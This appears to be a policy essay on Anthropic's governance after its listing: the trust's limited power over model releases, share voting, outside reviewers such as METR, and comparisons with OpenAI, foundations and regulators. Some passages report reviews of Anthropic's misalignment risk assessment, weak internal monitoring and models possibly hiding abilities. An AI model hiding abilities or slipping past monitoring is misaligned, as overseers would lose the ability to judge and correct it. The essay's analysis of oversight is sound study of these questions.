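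Anthropic's board picked the first trustees in 2023, but trustees now choose their own successors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), they vote by majority after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee, and they serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. Anthropic says they also consult the company about new appointments. The notice gives Daniela Amodei, who sits on that committee, a chance to object early, though not a veto. A trustee who wants another year needs the other trustees' support rather than the chief executive's, but one who often disagrees with the others could lose the seat within months.

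In its 2023 description of the trust, Anthropic wrote that the arrangements should "insulate the Trustees from financial interest in Anthropic", but it did not mention their pay. A fixed cash fee would fit that aim, as long as executives could not raise or cut it. Small indirect holdings are harder to avoid now that the company is listed, because index funds will buy its shares, but such holdings hardly matter. If a trustee has $2 million in a fund that keeps 2% of its money in Anthropic, a 5% fall in Anthropic's share price costs the trustee $2,000.

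Donations could be a bigger problem. Shah and Fontaine run nonprofits, which depend on donations. Anthropic's founders have pledged most of their wealth to charity, and the company has put 846.8 million shares into its Public Benefit Fund. There is no evidence that this money has influenced any trustee. Still, the rules on independence should bar gifts from the company, its fund or its founders to a trustee's employer during the trustee's term and for a few years afterwards.

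The trustees would also need technical help in a dispute over a model. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. None of the current four made their career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Bernanke may be very good at resisting pressure from people with money at stake, but he can't be expected to know whether a model's biological weapons test was too easy.

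### Who votes on what

Anthropic has five classes of shares, three of which give their holders votes but no claim on profits. The trust holds the only Class T share, which since February 2026 has entitled it to elect four of the seven directors. It can also remove them. One of the four seats requires additional approval to fill, and without it the trust would have elected only three directors, less than a majority.

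A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the other three directors. Issuing more shares can't dilute that vote. Dario Amodei does not control the share alone, since he needs three other founders to form a majority. If there is no majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A shares, the ordinary shares that the public can buy. The special vote ends once the founders' company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

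Founders of technology companies often keep control in this way. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Anthropic's founders had a particular reason to want such shares because they own so little of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* cites a report that Amodei's stake, then put at about 2%, was among the smallest for any founder and chief executive taking a company public in recent decades.

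Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which let them vote only on certain matters. Amazon, Google and other business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as Class A shares but generally no vote.

| Decision | Who makes it |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing trustees | The existing trustees, by majority vote |
| Electing four of the seven directors | The trust, with additional approval needed for one seat |
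| Electing the other three directors | Class F and Class A holders, with 50.1% of the vote going to the founders' company |
| Other general shareholder matters | Class F and Class A holders, in the same proportions |
| Certain limited matters | Class E holders have a vote |
| Appointing and dismissing the chief executive | The board |
| Releasing a model | Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
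| Approving a Risk Report when a marginal risk argument plays a major role | The board and the trust, both of which must agree |

The founders' majority also affects the board's committees. In its share-sale filing, Anthropic describes itself as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq does not require such companies to have a majority of independent directors or fully independent pay and nominating committees. Anthropic can therefore keep a founder on its nominating committee, which most listed companies could not do.

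### What the trust can do about one release

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model on 15 June. On 1 June the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk assessment. Most of the trustees think the safeguards are too weak, and they have two weeks to intervene before the release.

If the case for release depends heavily on a marginal risk argument, the trustees can decline to approve the Risk Report. They could do this in a day because they don't need to persuade the board or find new directors. But if the company argues that its safeguards are good enough on their own, the trustees have no vote. Anthropic's filing expressly denies them authority over day-to-day management and strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

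The trustees can still give advice and ask the company to have outsiders review the assessment. A careful review takes weeks, and asking for one doesn't delay the model's release unless the chief executive or the board agrees to wait. The trustees can also comment publicly, since Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from them. But the report is annual, so an objection to a June release might not appear there until the following year.

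The trustees' remaining power is to replace directors. Under the rules, they could agree on 3 June to remove all four directors they elect, but with four trustees in office, they might split evenly and do nothing. If they agreed, they would need replacements at once, because the three remaining directors would be too few for a quorum. The chief executive would keep running the company, and the model would be released on schedule.

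The trust has not always found directors quickly. loops reports that Jay Kreps, a director the trust had elected, resigned in May 2026 and that his seat was still empty on 7 October. A foundation can move faster when it has someone ready. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls about 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes Ozempic. On 21 October 2025, the company announced that its chair and six other directors would leave after a disagreement with the foundation. On 14 November, shareholders elected the head of the foundation as the new chair.

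That took 24 days. On the same timetable, Anthropic's new directors would arrive on 27 June, twelve days after the release, and would still have to study the evidence. If the other three directors opposed them, all four would have to vote together to withdraw the model or dismiss the chief executive.

The trustees' power to replace directors probably works better as a threat than when it is used, because directors who want to keep their seats have a reason to listen when the trustees call on 2 June. But the threat is hard to use in a close case, since few trustees would dismiss four respected people over one uncertain test result.

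A right to postpone any release for 30 days would suit the trust much better, because it would give trustees time to commission a review and question the directors. The delay would end automatically, so overcautious trustees could do only limited harm. The trustees should also have early notice of planned releases, a small technical staff and a list of people who have agreed to join the board at short notice.

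### Changing the trust without its consent

Anthropic called the trust an experiment in 2023 and designed it to be changeable. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by the trust's designers, describes the original rules for amending it. The trustees could agree on an amendment with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A sufficiently large majority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. The designers called this a failsafe, and the required majority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful.

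Under those terms, the trustees and directors could make amendments on their own only until February 2026, when the trust gained the right to elect four directors. The failsafe is the provision that threatens the trust's independence, and its strength depends on how large a majority it requires and who can vote.

In the charter in force just before the listing, loops found no provision for other shareholders to override the trust, and concluded that any such provision must be in the trust agreement. Loops also found that converting the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of other shareholders. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a clause from an older charter with several ways to reach a required majority, including 85% of the general voting power excluding Class T shares. Readers could easily mistake that figure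 for the majority needed to override the trust. Where an override provision sits matters because Delaware law generally gives a class of shares its own vote on charter amendments that would damage its rights, but a change to the trust agreement could alter how the trustees may use the Class T share without changing the share itself.

The listing has also changed who can assemble a majority. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders need the employees' help to overrule the trust, that requirement is a safeguard against a founder acting on a whim. Anthropic's staff may well include people who would vote for caution, although most of them would also lose money if a refusal lowered the share price.

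Someone must still be able to overrule the trustees. They choose their own successors and own none of the company, so without a failsafe nobody could correct a group that became incompetent or pursued a private cause. A delay would reduce the danger that the failsafe is misused. For example, an amendment might take effect six months after the vote and not apply to any release already in dispute, so that founders and employees could fix a badly designed trust but not force through a particular launch.

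### Who can take the trust to court

Anthropic set up the trust as a purpose trust, which exists to pursue an aim rather than to benefit particular people. In an ordinary trust, a beneficiary can sue trustees who neglect their duties. Anthropic's trust is meant to benefit humanity as a whole and has no particular beneficiary who could sue, so the agreement has to specify who may enforce it.

Sharma reports that the trustees, the company and the founders' company each have that right. Outside shareholders have it only if they have held, alone or as a group, at least 10% of the relevant votes continuously for a year. They must also stay above 10% until the lawsuit ends. The calculation leaves out the founders' Class F share and any shares owned by the trustees.

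Very few investors could meet that condition. Yahoo News valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion at the listing price (quoted in *Anthropic goes public*, Vonk 2026). Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund own about a third of the stock, and nearly all of their shares carry no votes. That leaves perhaps $1 trillion in voting shares, so 10% would cost about $100 billion. An investor who first bought at the listing couldn't sue until November 2027. Large fund managers might eventually reach 10% between them, but they rarely sue over how a company is run and would be more likely to complain about too much caution than too little.

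The limits apply only to enforcing the trust agreement, and shareholders keep their other legal rights. They are sensible because without them an investor with a hundred shares could tie up the trustees in litigation after every delay. But if the trustees are too passive, the company and its founders, who could sue them, would have little reason to do so. Anthropic could address this by giving the same right to sue to a public official or to an independent organisation with no shares.

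### Is the trust powerless?

Critics worried about these questions long before the listing. A 2024 post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that nobody could assess the failsafe without knowing the required majorities. It also suggested that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own enough of the company to use the failsafe. In October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque and noted that its terms were still undisclosed. Anthropic filed the trust agreement publicly four days later.

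The filings address part of the criticism. Zinner reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock after the offering and Google 13.4%, but both hold Class N shares, which carry no general voting rights. The seven companies that bought $26 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the offering, including Nvidia and Microsoft, also received Class N shares. An investor revolt against the trust therefore looks much less likely than in 2024. The trust also now has the right to elect a majority of the board, which it lacked in 2024.

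However, business partners can put pressure on Anthropic without having votes. The company had about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments falling due in the year after September 2026. Suppliers have rights over when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Even if the trust chooses directors who don't answer to investors, those directors still have to meet the company's commitments.

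Over several years, the trust can change the kind of people who oversee Anthropic. It is poorly suited to deciding on particular models, because it has little control over what the company does in the next two weeks. The founders, whose conflict of interest is among the largest, may also be able to overrule it with their employees' help.

### How OpenAI's board lost in 2023

OpenAI's experience shows how little power formal control can give a board in a crisis. In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving few details. Over the next three days they appointed two interim chief executives, while Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him.

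Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Within five days the board agreed to Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. Many employees admired Altman or thought the board had behaved badly. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed.

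The dispute may not have been mainly about safety. Fortune reports that safety concerns were part of it, but the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors caused it, not worries about product safety. Either way, the board had the legal right to act but could not sustain its decision for a week.

The directors made this worse by failing to settle on a successor or give staff an explanation that might have persuaded them. A body that may have to remove a chief executive should have an interim leader ready, a written account of its reasons, and a plan for paying staff whose share sale is at risk. Better preparation might still not have been enough, because a company whose value lies in its researchers can't easily withstand their departure. Anthropic's employees could also threaten to leave, whatever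 votes their Class E shares carry.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI kept nonprofit control when it restructured in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the new public benefit corporation and can remove them at any time, whereas Anthropic's trust elects four of seven directors. The foundation's safety committee can also halt a release directly. On paper, this would work much better than replacing directors when a dispute has a two-week deadline.

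However, the foundation has a financial interest in these decisions because it received about 26% of the company in the restructuring, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. If a delay reduced the company's value by 5%, the foundation would have $6.5 billion less for its charitable work. Its directors would not lose that money personally, but they might find it hard to give up grants for medical research because of an uncertain test. The rule that they consider only the mission in safety decisions helps less than it seems to, because the grants serve the mission too. Anthropic's trust avoids this problem because its share has no claim on profits.

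OpenAI's arrangement has a clear advantage in enforcement. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the foundation as a charity, and they negotiated many of its safety powers. If its directors neglected the mission, either attorney general could take them to court without owning any stock, let alone $100 billion of it. But they might be busy, or reluctant to confront an important local employer.

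The foundation's main weakness is the overlap between its board and the company's. The nine directors who sit on both would have to remove themselves to replace the company's directors. A rule already keeps the safety committee's chair off the company's board. Extending it to most of the foundation's directors would make the foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors much more credible.

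### Fried's case against guardians

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, argued in 2026 that giving power to guardians of a mission can harm investors and also fail the mission. One of his examples is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. Fortune reports that seven US states then withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. Fried told the magazine that the guardians could do what they liked "no matter how much damage it would inflict on Unilever", and that removing them was difficult.

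OpenAI illustrates his argument about the mission. The attempt to remove Altman endangered the investors' money, but the board also lost its most safety-minded members as a result, and several well-known safety researchers left later. Someone who wanted a more cautious OpenAI could reasonably conclude that the board would have done better to wait.

Ben & Jerry's guardians were hard to remove, while OpenAI's were gone within a week. Even so, Ben & Jerry's guardians did not get everything they wanted, since Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company in 2022 and the ice cream stayed on sale. Taken alone, the Ben & Jerry's case would lead a designer to make guardians weaker, and the OpenAI case to make them stronger.

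Harm to investors is also a poor way to judge a trust meant to protect safety. Ben & Jerry's board took a position on a political dispute that had little to do with the safety of ice cream. A trust that stops an AI company from releasing a dangerous model protects people who never agreed to take the risk, which may justify the investors' loss. Anthropic's investors knew about the trust when they bought shares, and they paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 the company had first proposed. They may have accepted the chance that a refusal would lose them money, or assumed that the trust would never refuse anything.

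Fried's objection is strongest when guardians have wide powers and no clear task. Trustees who can intervene in anything may use their authority on issues that divide the staff, and then lack support when a model is dangerous. A narrow power to postpone releases, with written reasons and a deadline, would be easier to defend and less likely to provoke employees, because it wouldn't threaten the chief executive's job.

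### Foundation-owned companies in Denmark

Two famous failures are weak evidence of how such arrangements usually work. Denmark has many more cases, because foundations control some of its largest companies, including Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, compared types of owner among the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that foundation-owned companies performed no worse than the rest. Economists might expect them to do worse, because the foundations have no owners of their own and so could tolerate lazy managers and poor returns.

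Thomsen and several colleagues reported in 2018 that foundation-owned Danish companies also replaced their managers less often than other companies, carried less debt and survived longer. These findings are encouraging for anyone who wants companies to plan for the long term. But if a foundation is meant to protect safety, replacing managers less often is a drawback if it means the foundation waits too long to confront a chief executive.

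In a study that bears more directly on OpenAI, Henry Hansmann, a Yale law professor, and Thomsen examined more than 100 foundation-owned Danish companies between 2003 and 2008. They measured how separate each foundation was from its company, for instance by whether the same people sat on both boards. Companies performed better when the separation was greater. Their explanation is that a more distant foundation can judge managers more objectively, while one that shares its directors with the company tends to become part of management. If the same holds in AI, the overlap between OpenAI's two boards is a mistake even commercially.

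None of these studies can show that foundation ownership caused the results. Founders tend to hand over companies that are already successful, and a well-run company may be more willing to keep its foundation at a distance. Danish foundations usually own a large part of the company, so they lose money when it does badly, whereas Anthropic's trust has no such stake. Denmark also has a public authority that supervises these foundations.

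The studies weaken Fried's claim about investors, because they show that a company can prosper for decades under owners who don't seek profit for themselves. They provide little evidence on his claim about the mission, because Thomsen and his colleagues measured profits, debt and survival. A foundation that owns a brewer also seldom has to decide whether the company's best new product is too dangerous to sell.

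## Using outside reviewers and regulators

An outside reviewer can be free of a safety officer's ties to the company, and so is well placed to judge close cases. But how much outside reviewers help depends on what happens when they object.

If outside reviewers can only publish comments, the chief executive can release a model anyway and accept the criticism. If the company has promised to get their approval first, an objection delays the release, but the company can usually rewrite its own promise. A regulator's decision binds the company even if the company never agreed to the arrangement, and only a court or legislature can overturn that decision. Anthropic's outside reviewers can comment on its decisions but cannot block them.

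### When Anthropic must ask for a review

Section 3.6 of Anthropic's policy requires an external review of a Risk Report only if Anthropic has concluded that a model in the report crosses its automated research threshold and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to meaningfully judge whether they agree with the company. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each find that the redactions go that far. But the chief executive and the officer normally decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, so they largely control whether an outsider has to check their work.

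Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a public or private review of any Risk Report, and the company has needed the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. This is better than letting the chief executive pick the reviewer alone, although the company still proposes the candidates.

Anthropic's declaration in November that it had met the threshold should also lead to a review. Its plan for that threshold calls for at least one "disinterested" outside party to review its Risk Reports, and the next report is due by mid-February 2027. It is less clear whether the mandatory rule applies, because that depends on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have done so.

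Reviewers must know how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead, and they must have reasons to be candid. Anthropic says, for example, that a team should not be chosen if its revenue and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with it. The ban on close personal relationships covers relatives, romantic partners and people who share a home, but not old friends or former colleagues, who are common in a field as small as AI safety.

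Reviewers receive the whole report except for anything Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons. They assess its reasoning, state any disagreements and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They also judge whether the redactions in the public version are justified. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about the company.

The timetable is the weakest part of these rules. The chief executive and the officer normally approve a report before it goes to the board and the trust. Anthropic sends it to reviewers within a week of that and asks for comments within 30 days. If the board receives a report on 1 June, the reviewers may get it on 8 June and publish on 8 July. A model released on 15 June would by then have been on sale for 23 days. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider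 a report, but it has not promised this, and no rule requires it to delay a release until the review is finished.

### METR's reviews of the August report

On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and its comments led to only minor changes.

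The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

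The disagreement matters more than the shared rating because a company that relies on its models' limitations needs a new argument whenever it builds a more capable one. Anthropic introduced its next two models 20 days after the review appeared. The review isn't publicly known to have led to any delay or new safeguard, and the policy didn't even require Anthropic to reply. The review was also late, since it assessed the company's position on 15 July but appeared 97 days later.

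Published comment can still change what a company writes. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion of Anthropic's previous report, from February, that the risk was very low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response to the exchange. But a company gives up much less by correcting a risk report than by holding back a model.

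METR saw far more when it studied how quickly AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From 12 August to 29 October, it saw test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and talked with researchers, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models. Most of the METR team concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

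The same work revealed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In its public August report, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", but in the private version it said it was plausible that the company had exceeded that factor. Readers could not have learned this without an outsider who had seen both versions.

They still couldn't check most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That is a reasonable concern about research methods, but Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the redactions. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa identifies McCandlish as the Responsible Scaling Officer,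 so Kaplan has apparently handed the post back to him.

Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met. The findings may have made it harder for Anthropic to keep saying it hadn't been, but the timing alone doesn't show that they prompted the declaration.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic gave METR more freedom in October. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that its embedded evaluators would include a METR team, which would publish its risk assessments. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require the team to remove some sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

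Amodei compared this arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges (2026) answers in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The second point defeats the comparison, because bank supervisors get their powers from the law. A bank can't remove them for criticising it, and they can order it to stop an unsafe practice.

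Gyges also questions METR's independence, quoting its own disclosure that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. METR's reviews of Anthropic have not been flattering, which is some evidence that friendship does not decide its conclusions. But social ties are most likely to matter in a close case, where a slightly kinder reading of the evidence would look reasonable.

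METR seems to depend on AI companies more for access than for money. As of 2025 it did not accept payment from them for its evaluations, but it couldn't do much of its work without their cooperation. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a financial conflict of interest. In December 2025 the consultancy agreed to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude and to sell services built on it, so it earns more if customers trust Claude.

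Even an independent evaluator would struggle to give a firm answer because, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. An outside approval would therefore be an expert opinion, and a company could look for a lenient expert. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows one way to make this harder. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the same pilot assessment, so readers could compare four companies examined by one evaluator.

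### An experiment on who pays the checker

Companies in most industries choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Gujarat's factories had to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution. The factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, less than proper measurements would usually cost, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

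The experiment covered 473 factories over two years, and about half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900;
- independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings;
- in the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

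Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. The new rules cut this share by 80%, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from using better firms.

Pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at those with the highest readings, which faced the harshest penalties. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did, according to Duflo and colleagues' research summary. 3ie, an organisation that supported the study, reported that the regulator was changing its rules in response.

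The researchers introduced the rules as a package, so the experiment can't show which one had the most effect. They argue that each rule supports the others. A factory could bribe an assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and repeating them would achieve less if a lenient auditor could still expect more business. A regulator that copied only the central fund would have no good reason to expect an 80% improvement.

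Pollution is also easier to check than the danger of an AI model. Two engineers who sample the same chimney within a fortnight should get similar numbers, but two evaluators might reasonably disagree about whether a model is hiding an ability. The Gujarat rules would therefore work best for tests with a clear score, such as how often safeguards block requests for help with a weapon. AI companies could pay into a common fund that assigned evaluators to models at random and had a second team repeat one test in five. This would need several capable evaluators, and there are not many yet. The fund would also have to guarantee access to the models, because an evaluator who isn't paid by the company may still fear being denied access next time.

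### Committees that monitor drug trials

Many large drug trials have a data monitoring committee, usually a few doctors and statisticians, which sees the results while the trial is running. Patients and their doctors don't know who is taking the new drug, and the company is not supposed to see results comparing the two groups. In 2006 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration advised against appointing members with serious financial conflicts of interest. Before the trial begins, the committee normally agrees on statistical limits for recommending that the trial stop.

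Such a committee can usually only recommend stopping a trial, but its advice can be very hard to ignore. On 2 December 2006, the committee monitoring a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib told the company that 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on torcetrapib, and its chief executive had praised it to investors two days earlier. The company abandoned the drug the same day, and its market value fell by about $21 billion when trading resumed.

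Pfizer's executives might have stopped the trial without a committee, but they would have had months to find innocent explanations for the early deaths. The committee gave them a clear warning before they could do so. If they had ignored it, they would have been giving patients a drug that independent doctors had just advised against, and would later have had to explain that choice to the regulator.

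An AI company could use the same method in its trials of biological risk. In an uplift trial, some volunteers use a model to attempt a task related to making a weapon, and others attempt it without the model. Amodei mentions worrying results from such trials in a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A committee of outsiders could set the limits in advance, read the results before any executive does and recommend whether to release the model.

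This would work less well for misalignment, because there is no comparison group and staff see the model's behaviour every day. A new drug also reaches only a few thousand consenting patients at first, while an AI company may release a model to millions of people at once. So the committee would have to make its recommendation before release, early enough for the company to act on it.

For close decisions, a company could require outside reviewers' approval rather than just their recommendation. The trust might keep a list of five qualified reviewers and pick two at random, who would receive the draft assessment at the same time as the chief executive. The company would hold back the model until both approved it, unless the special committee overrode a refusal and published its reasons. If a reviewer didn't answer within 30 days, another from the list would take over, so a missing answer wouldn't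 count as approval or block the model indefinitely. The company could still abolish the system, but requiring six months' notice would prevent it from doing so to push through a particular launch.

### What current laws require

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States mostly require companies to write down how they manage severe risks and to follow what they write. None of them takes the threshold decision away from the chief executive. The table compares two US state laws with the EU's rules and a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the White House.

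| Measure | Responsibility inside the company | Outside review | Power over a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Separate people oversee, manage and check severe risks | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | The company publishes its own governance practices | The company describes how it uses outsiders | None; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
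| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | None; fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | No known rule on who decides | Companies pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators | None |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a rule on independence. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, although Meta refused. In the code's example arrangement, a board committee oversees severe risks, and the executive who monitors them can't also run research or product development. Under the code, companies should also give risk staff enough independence to assess risks without bias. The code does not stop that executive, or the chief executive, from owning billions of dollars in shares.

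Signatories must also normally use independent external evaluators, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they searched early and found nobody qualified. They send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by about the time of its release, but they don't need the office's permission to release it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching the act, and it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn. The regulator can therefore make its own decision about a model, but generally only after the chief executive has decided to release it.

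California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers their internal governance and how they review risks before a release. A company whose framework made its chief executive the sole decision-maker could comply with the law by following that framework. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits before passing the bill. The maximum fine is tiny compared with the $750 million that a delay could cost the hypothetical chief executive.

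The law may not cover everything a company promises. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, has criticised Anthropic's compliance framework for being weaker than the policy and for including nothing binding on models used only inside the company. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's account of the exchange. If Anthropic ignored section 3.4 of its policy, it would therefore not necessarily break SB 53's requirement that companies follow their frameworks. It could still be liable for misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risks.

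The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Even with the ban, the company would have first decided whether a risk was unreasonable, and the state's attorney general could have challenged that decision in court.

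Federal law had not settled the question by late October 2026. Congress had a proposal called the Frontier Act, and a draft bill by Anthropic had leaked. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's draft was stronger than the Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Calvin objected that the draft seemed to make it enormously hard for the government to block a model. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. An AI company that drafts the rules for stopping its own releases has the same conflict of interest as a chief executive who writes the recusal list.

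Anthropic nevertheless endorses something stronger than any of these laws, writing in its policy that the best approach is probably for third parties to oversee every relevant developer and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. Because competitors would need the same approval, such a system would ease competitive pressure, which recusal and pay rules can't do. A chief executive could wait for a decision without assuming that a less careful company would use the time to get ahead.

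A regulator's officials might refuse too much for fear of blame, or approve too much because their government wants to stay ahead of another country. The regulator would need to pay enough to hire people who could earn millions at the companies they regulate. Without its own testers and computing power, it would come to depend on the companies' staff, as the FAA depended on Boeing's.

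## Deferring executive pay

If the chief executive keeps any say over releases, the company can still change what the executive gains from them. Banks have the most experience with such pay rules, because a bank may pay a bonus for a trade long before it learns whether the trade was wise. Suppose a trader sells insurance against a housing crash. The premiums look like profit for five years, and in the sixth the bank pays out more than it collected. By then the trader has received five annual bonuses and keeps them. If the bank had instead held back most of each bonus for six years, it could still cancel that money.

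An AI model can likewise earn revenue from the day it is released, while a serious flaw in its safeguards may take years to cause harm.

### Did pay cause the losses of 2008?

The American investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. Each bank's chief executive lost more than $900 million on paper, measured from the peak share price about a year earlier. Several commentators concluded that pay could not have encouraged the banks' gambles, since nobody would knowingly risk so much of their own money.

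In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) added up what the top five executives at each bank had taken out before the collapse. The table excludes salaries and gives amounts in 2009 dollars.

| Top five executives, 2000–2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net cash from selling shares and options | $1,106 million | $850 million |
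| Value of shares left after the collapse | $29 million | Nothing |
| Total | $1,462 million | $1,014 million |
| Value of their holdings in early 2000 | $798 million | $601 million |
| Gain over the period | $664 million | $413 million |

Shareholders who held on throughout lost most of their money. Neither bank recovered any of the bonuses, although the record profits they were based on had largely disappeared. Bebchuk and colleagues argue that the executives had a reason to accept a higher chance of disaster at some unknown date in return for good results sooner, but acknowledge that their figures can't show whether this reason affected any decision. They don't think the executives saw the collapse coming, because executives who did would have sold all their shares.

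*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) studied 98 US financial companies and reached a different conclusion. The companies' chief executives lost an average of $31.5 million each on their shares, though the median loss was only $5.1 million. More than three-quarters reported no sales of shares they had held at the end of 2006. After adjustment for differences such as size, banks that paid larger cash bonuses relative to salary did no worse in the crisis than others.

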